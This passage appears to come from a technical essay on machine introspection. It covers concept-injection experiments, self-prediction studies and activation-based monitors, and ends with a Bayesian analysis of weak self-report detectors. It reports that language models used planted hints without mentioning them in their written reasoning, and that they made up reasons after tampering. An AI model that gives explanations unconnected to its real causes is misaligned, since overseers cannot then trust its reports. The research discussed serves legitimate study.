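*H* is the hit rate (the share of real events that the agent reports), and *F* is the false-alarm rate on the sham runs. *Φ⁻¹* converts each rate into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An alert with 90% hits and 1% false alarms scores about 3.6. One with 20% hits and the same false-alarm rate scores about 1.5, and an agent that gives the same answer every time scores zero.

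### Reports that are read and reports that are reconstructed

Suppose Mike asks the delivery robot why it took the ramp. If the robot keeps a journal, a routine can fetch the 10:06 entry and turn it into a sentence. That report will be wrong only if the entry is wrong or the routine misreads it, and an engineer can test for both errors.

If a language model controls the robot and there is no journal, Mike will still get an answer. The model may reply that the lift was out of order because that is a plausible reason for taking a ramp, whether or not it affected the choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. Models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. The survey compares this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 finding that people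 confidently give reasons for their choices that demonstrably did not cause them.

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, offer a way to classify both kinds of report. They define introspection broadly, as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states so it can use the information to control what it is doing. They describe three ways these processes can vary. A process can be direct, with the state itself causing the report, or indirect. Its output can be more like a belief (conceptual) or more like a sensation. And the rest of the system may or may not be able to change how the process works.

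| | Reading the goal stack | A language model explaining its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect? | Direct | Often unclear: it may use its internal state, or guess from its own earlier text |
| Conceptual? | Yes, a sentence that reasoning can use | Yes, ordinary language |
| Flexible? | Hardly: the robot chooses when and where to look, but not how | Very: the answer can change with training and with the wording of the question |

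Both processes produce sentences, so their reports look alike once they are in awareness. The robot should therefore store each report with its source. Flexibility also makes testing harder, because a model that reports accurately when asked a question one way may not do so when the question is reworded.

An indirect self-report can still be a good one. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a creature that cannot detect its emotions directly. Part of its brain monitors its raised voice and other people's frightened faces, and makes it see the color red when it is angry. They also point out that an ordinary computer easily tracks how much memory it is using and when each file last changed, while people cannot introspect when they formed a belief. A designer should have the agent read any fact that a program stores, and infer from indirect evidence only the facts that no part of the system stores,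 such as whether the agent has misunderstood an order.

Schubert's idea of explicit self-awareness gives a standard for the finished design. People should be able to examine and interpret the agent's self-knowledge. The agent should be able to express that knowledge, preferably in ordinary language, and reason with it in the same way as with everything else it knows. Schubert also expects the agent to have a rich model of its body, history, abilities and goals.

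An engineer can test the delivery robot against each condition. She looks for the sentence "I intend to take the west lift" in its memory, then asks the robot how it will get upstairs. Finally, she tells it that the west lift is closed, without mentioning its plans, and checks whether it changes them. A language model expresses itself very well, but much of what it might know about itself is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as sentences.

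### The robot that heard itself speak

In 2015 a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute gave three small humanoid robots a puzzle devised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In the puzzle, each robot receives a pill. Some pills do nothing and others make a robot unable to speak, and the robots can't tell which they received. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, describe how it went:

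1. The experimenters tapped each robot on the head in place of giving it a pill. They had muted two of the three.
2. They asked, "Which pill did you receive?"
3. Each robot tried to prove that it had not received a silencing pill. None had enough information, so each tried to answer "I don't know."
4. Only the third robot made a sound. It heard its own voice and added that fact to its knowledge.
5. It tried the proof again, succeeded, and announced that it now knew.

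The proof is short. In simplified notation, the robot already had the rule

*Took(I, SilencingPill) → ¬Speak(I)*

and when it added *Speak(I)*, *¬Took(I, SilencingPill)* followed. This is a small removal test in itself, because the robot faced the same question with and without one sentence about itself and could answer it only with that sentence. It also meets Schubert's third condition, since the robot combined an observation of itself with a general rule about pills.

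Bringsjord does not believe that any of these robots is really self-conscious, even if it passes the test. He holds that true self-consciousness requires felt experience and that a machine cannot have it. The group aimed to build robots that pass well-defined tests, and they call their claims structural.

The demonstration also has limits unrelated to feeling. The programmers supplied the rule about pills and the means of proof, so the robot did not have to work out which facts about itself were relevant. The difficult step is recognising its own voice. If a muted robot mistook its neighbour's voice for its own, it would reason correctly to the false conclusion that nobody had muted it. In an earlier demonstration in a simulator, the program skipped this step by giving the simulated robot the sentence "I said 'I don't know'", and a person then had to type the question again.

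### Can a language model predict itself?

A language model has no list of sentences about itself for an engineer to inspect, so researchers have to test its self-reports from outside. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour, for example whether they would continue a given number sequence with an even number. The researchers then had each model continue the same sequence in a separate conversation and compared the result with its prediction.

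Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on examples of its own behaviour. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to predict a different model, Llama 70B, using as many examples as Llama had received. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better, by 17 percentage points. When further training changed how a model behaved, its predictions changed too. But the method failed for long outputs such as stories.

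This is evidence that a model has information about itself that others lack, at least after training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) looked for the same advantage without any special training. When asked for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, models gave answers that matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

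Even in the positive result, the model may be answering questions about hypothetical cases by working out its response internally and reporting one property of it, rather than by observing a stored state. That is still useful to a designer, because a robot that can accurately predict what it would do doesn't need a separate record of its tendencies.

### The dispute over temperature

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. In the paper's example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants, considered how wild the sentence was, and correctly reported its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

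Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can report his fever accurately, and the fever caused his report, but he has not introspected. Song and colleagues would require privileged access, meaning that the model learns about its state more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation.

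They also repeated the experiment with four other models and more varied requests. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they were no better at judging themselves than at judging one another.

Comsa and Shanahan have a reasonable reply to the demand that introspection involve privileged access. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people discern their own mental states in much the same way as they discern other people's, so the demand might rule out much of human introspection. Kammerer and Frankish's definition doesn't require privileged access either. But the temperature reports still fail, because they were not accurate in the wider experiment.

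The definition a designer needs depends on the use. The delivery robot can check its gripper with a camera, and it doesn't matter that anyone else in the corridor could see the gripper too. Privileged access matters when someone wants to rely on the model's self-report instead of an outside check, because the report adds nothing if another model can infer the same thing from the same text.

### Planting a concept

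A stricter test changes something inside the model that no one could learn about from the text. Anthropic first reported such experiments in 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them in full. A language model processes text in a series of layers, which compute large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model read, for example, "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represents bread.

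Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to detect the injection and name the concept before mentioning the word for any other reason. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the right strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one.

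To check whether the pattern simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions and found no such effect. When the pattern was too strong, the model might talk about the concept or produce gibberish without detecting anything wrong. Detection also depended heavily on the explanation given in advance. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 trials suggested that the model had detected the concept.

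In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally replied that this was an accident. If Lindsey had planted the bread pattern in its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant to use the word, and it made up a reason for choosing it. So the model does seem to use its earlier internal state to judge what it intended, but tampering with that state can make its judgment wrong.

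Several groups later applied the method to models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) planted 821 concepts in two very large models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted the concept during one turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from what it had already computed.

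| Study and model | Reports when a concept was planted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept correctly named | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Up to 54% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 32% | 0 in 50 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | About 39% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
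| The same model, after reading how such detection might work | 39.9% | 0.8% |

These rates are not directly comparable. Most come from the layer or strength that worked best, and Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers. The last two rows give the probability the model assigned to "yes".

Reports also depended heavily on wording and training. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got their best result, 84% accuracy, with a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. The explanation that helped their main model lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Macar and colleagues found that before its later training, Gemma could not tell whether a concept had been planted and raised false alarms 42% of the time. When they suppressed the trained model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from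 zero to 7.3%. The low hit rates may therefore partly reflect a learned reluctance to claim inner states.

### What does the model detect?

Detecting a planted concept and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. Qwen3-235B named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the real concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then make up what it is.

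Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At one setting where Qwen did well, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes 16% of the time. It said yes more often to the real question, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more basic objection. If every trial is either normal or has a planted concept, "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, but its activations were left unchanged. The two models that best reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when "the text was manipulated"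 was offered as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from changed activations.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the change is internal and causes the report. In a harder task, models had to identify which of ten words carried the planted pattern. Three models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. However, when there was no pattern, the same models wrongly picked a word in 11% to 37% of trials.

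A self-observation can alert an agent to a problem without identifying the cause. If the delivery robot notices that something is unusual, it can check its plan, but it doesn't yet know whether the trouble is in its own processing or in an odd message from the mail room.

Ferrara's results make the strongest case for reading a model's state directly instead of relying on its self-reports. Over 78,000 measurements, eight models of up to 15 billion parameters did no better than chance at reporting whether someone had altered their processing. Yet in two of these models, a simple statistical classifier detected the change from the same activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers did not use. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right.

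Model size may explain part of the conflict with the other studies, but the three models Zou and colleagues tested were also small. Zou and colleagues had first selected the 300 concepts that worked best and tuned the strength of the pattern, which probably helped. The Claude models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A designer who can read a model's activations should therefore consider a classifier that puts its result into the context window as a sentence, such as "a monitor has detected signs of confusion about the current order". The classifier is also a trained system, so its hits and false alarms need to be measured too, but its result doesn't depend on how someone words a question.

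Even a model that could report its internal state might not be able to change it on request. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had four models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times while trying to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations. The models showed no reliable control. Telling an agent to "stay calm" or "stop thinking about the lift" is therefore a poor substitute for changing what is in its context window.

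### What a weak detector is worth

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and on one delivery in ten its processing is still taken up with a cancelled order. Before each delivery, the software asks whether anything is wrong. Suppose the model reports the problem 20% of the time when it is there and 1% of the time when it isn't. (Nobody has measured these rates for a natural fault of this kind. They are only similar to the results with planted concepts.) If the model reports a problem, the probability that there is one is

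*(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 69%*

If it reports nothing, the probability is

*(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 8%*

A report therefore raises the probability from 10% to about 69%, while the lack of a report lowers it only to about 8%. The software should take a report seriously but give almost no weight to the lack of one.

The value of a report depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure when it is low. Even after 100 trials without a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and a report would then mean only a 43% chance of a problem. With its refusals suppressed, Gemma had a hit rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. At those rates, the chance of a problem would be 49% after a report and 4% after no report. That detector catches three times as many problems as the first one, but its reports are less likely to be right.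 Reports are also less reliable when problems are rarer. If the fault occurred on one delivery in a thousand, a report from the first detector would be right only about 2% of the time.

The detector's value also depends on what the robot would do without it. Suppose a full check of the robot's plan counts as a loss of 1 unit and always finds the problem. If an unnoticed problem loses 20 units, the robot should check before every delivery, because even when the detector reports nothing, the expected loss from skipping the check is about 1.6 units. If an unnoticed problem loses only 1 unit, the robot should never check. The detector can affect the decision only when the loss from an unnoticed problem is between about 1.5 and 12 units. At 5 units, checking after each report saves an average of 0.07 units per delivery, so the question is worth asking only if the loss from the time and room it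 takes up is smaller than that.
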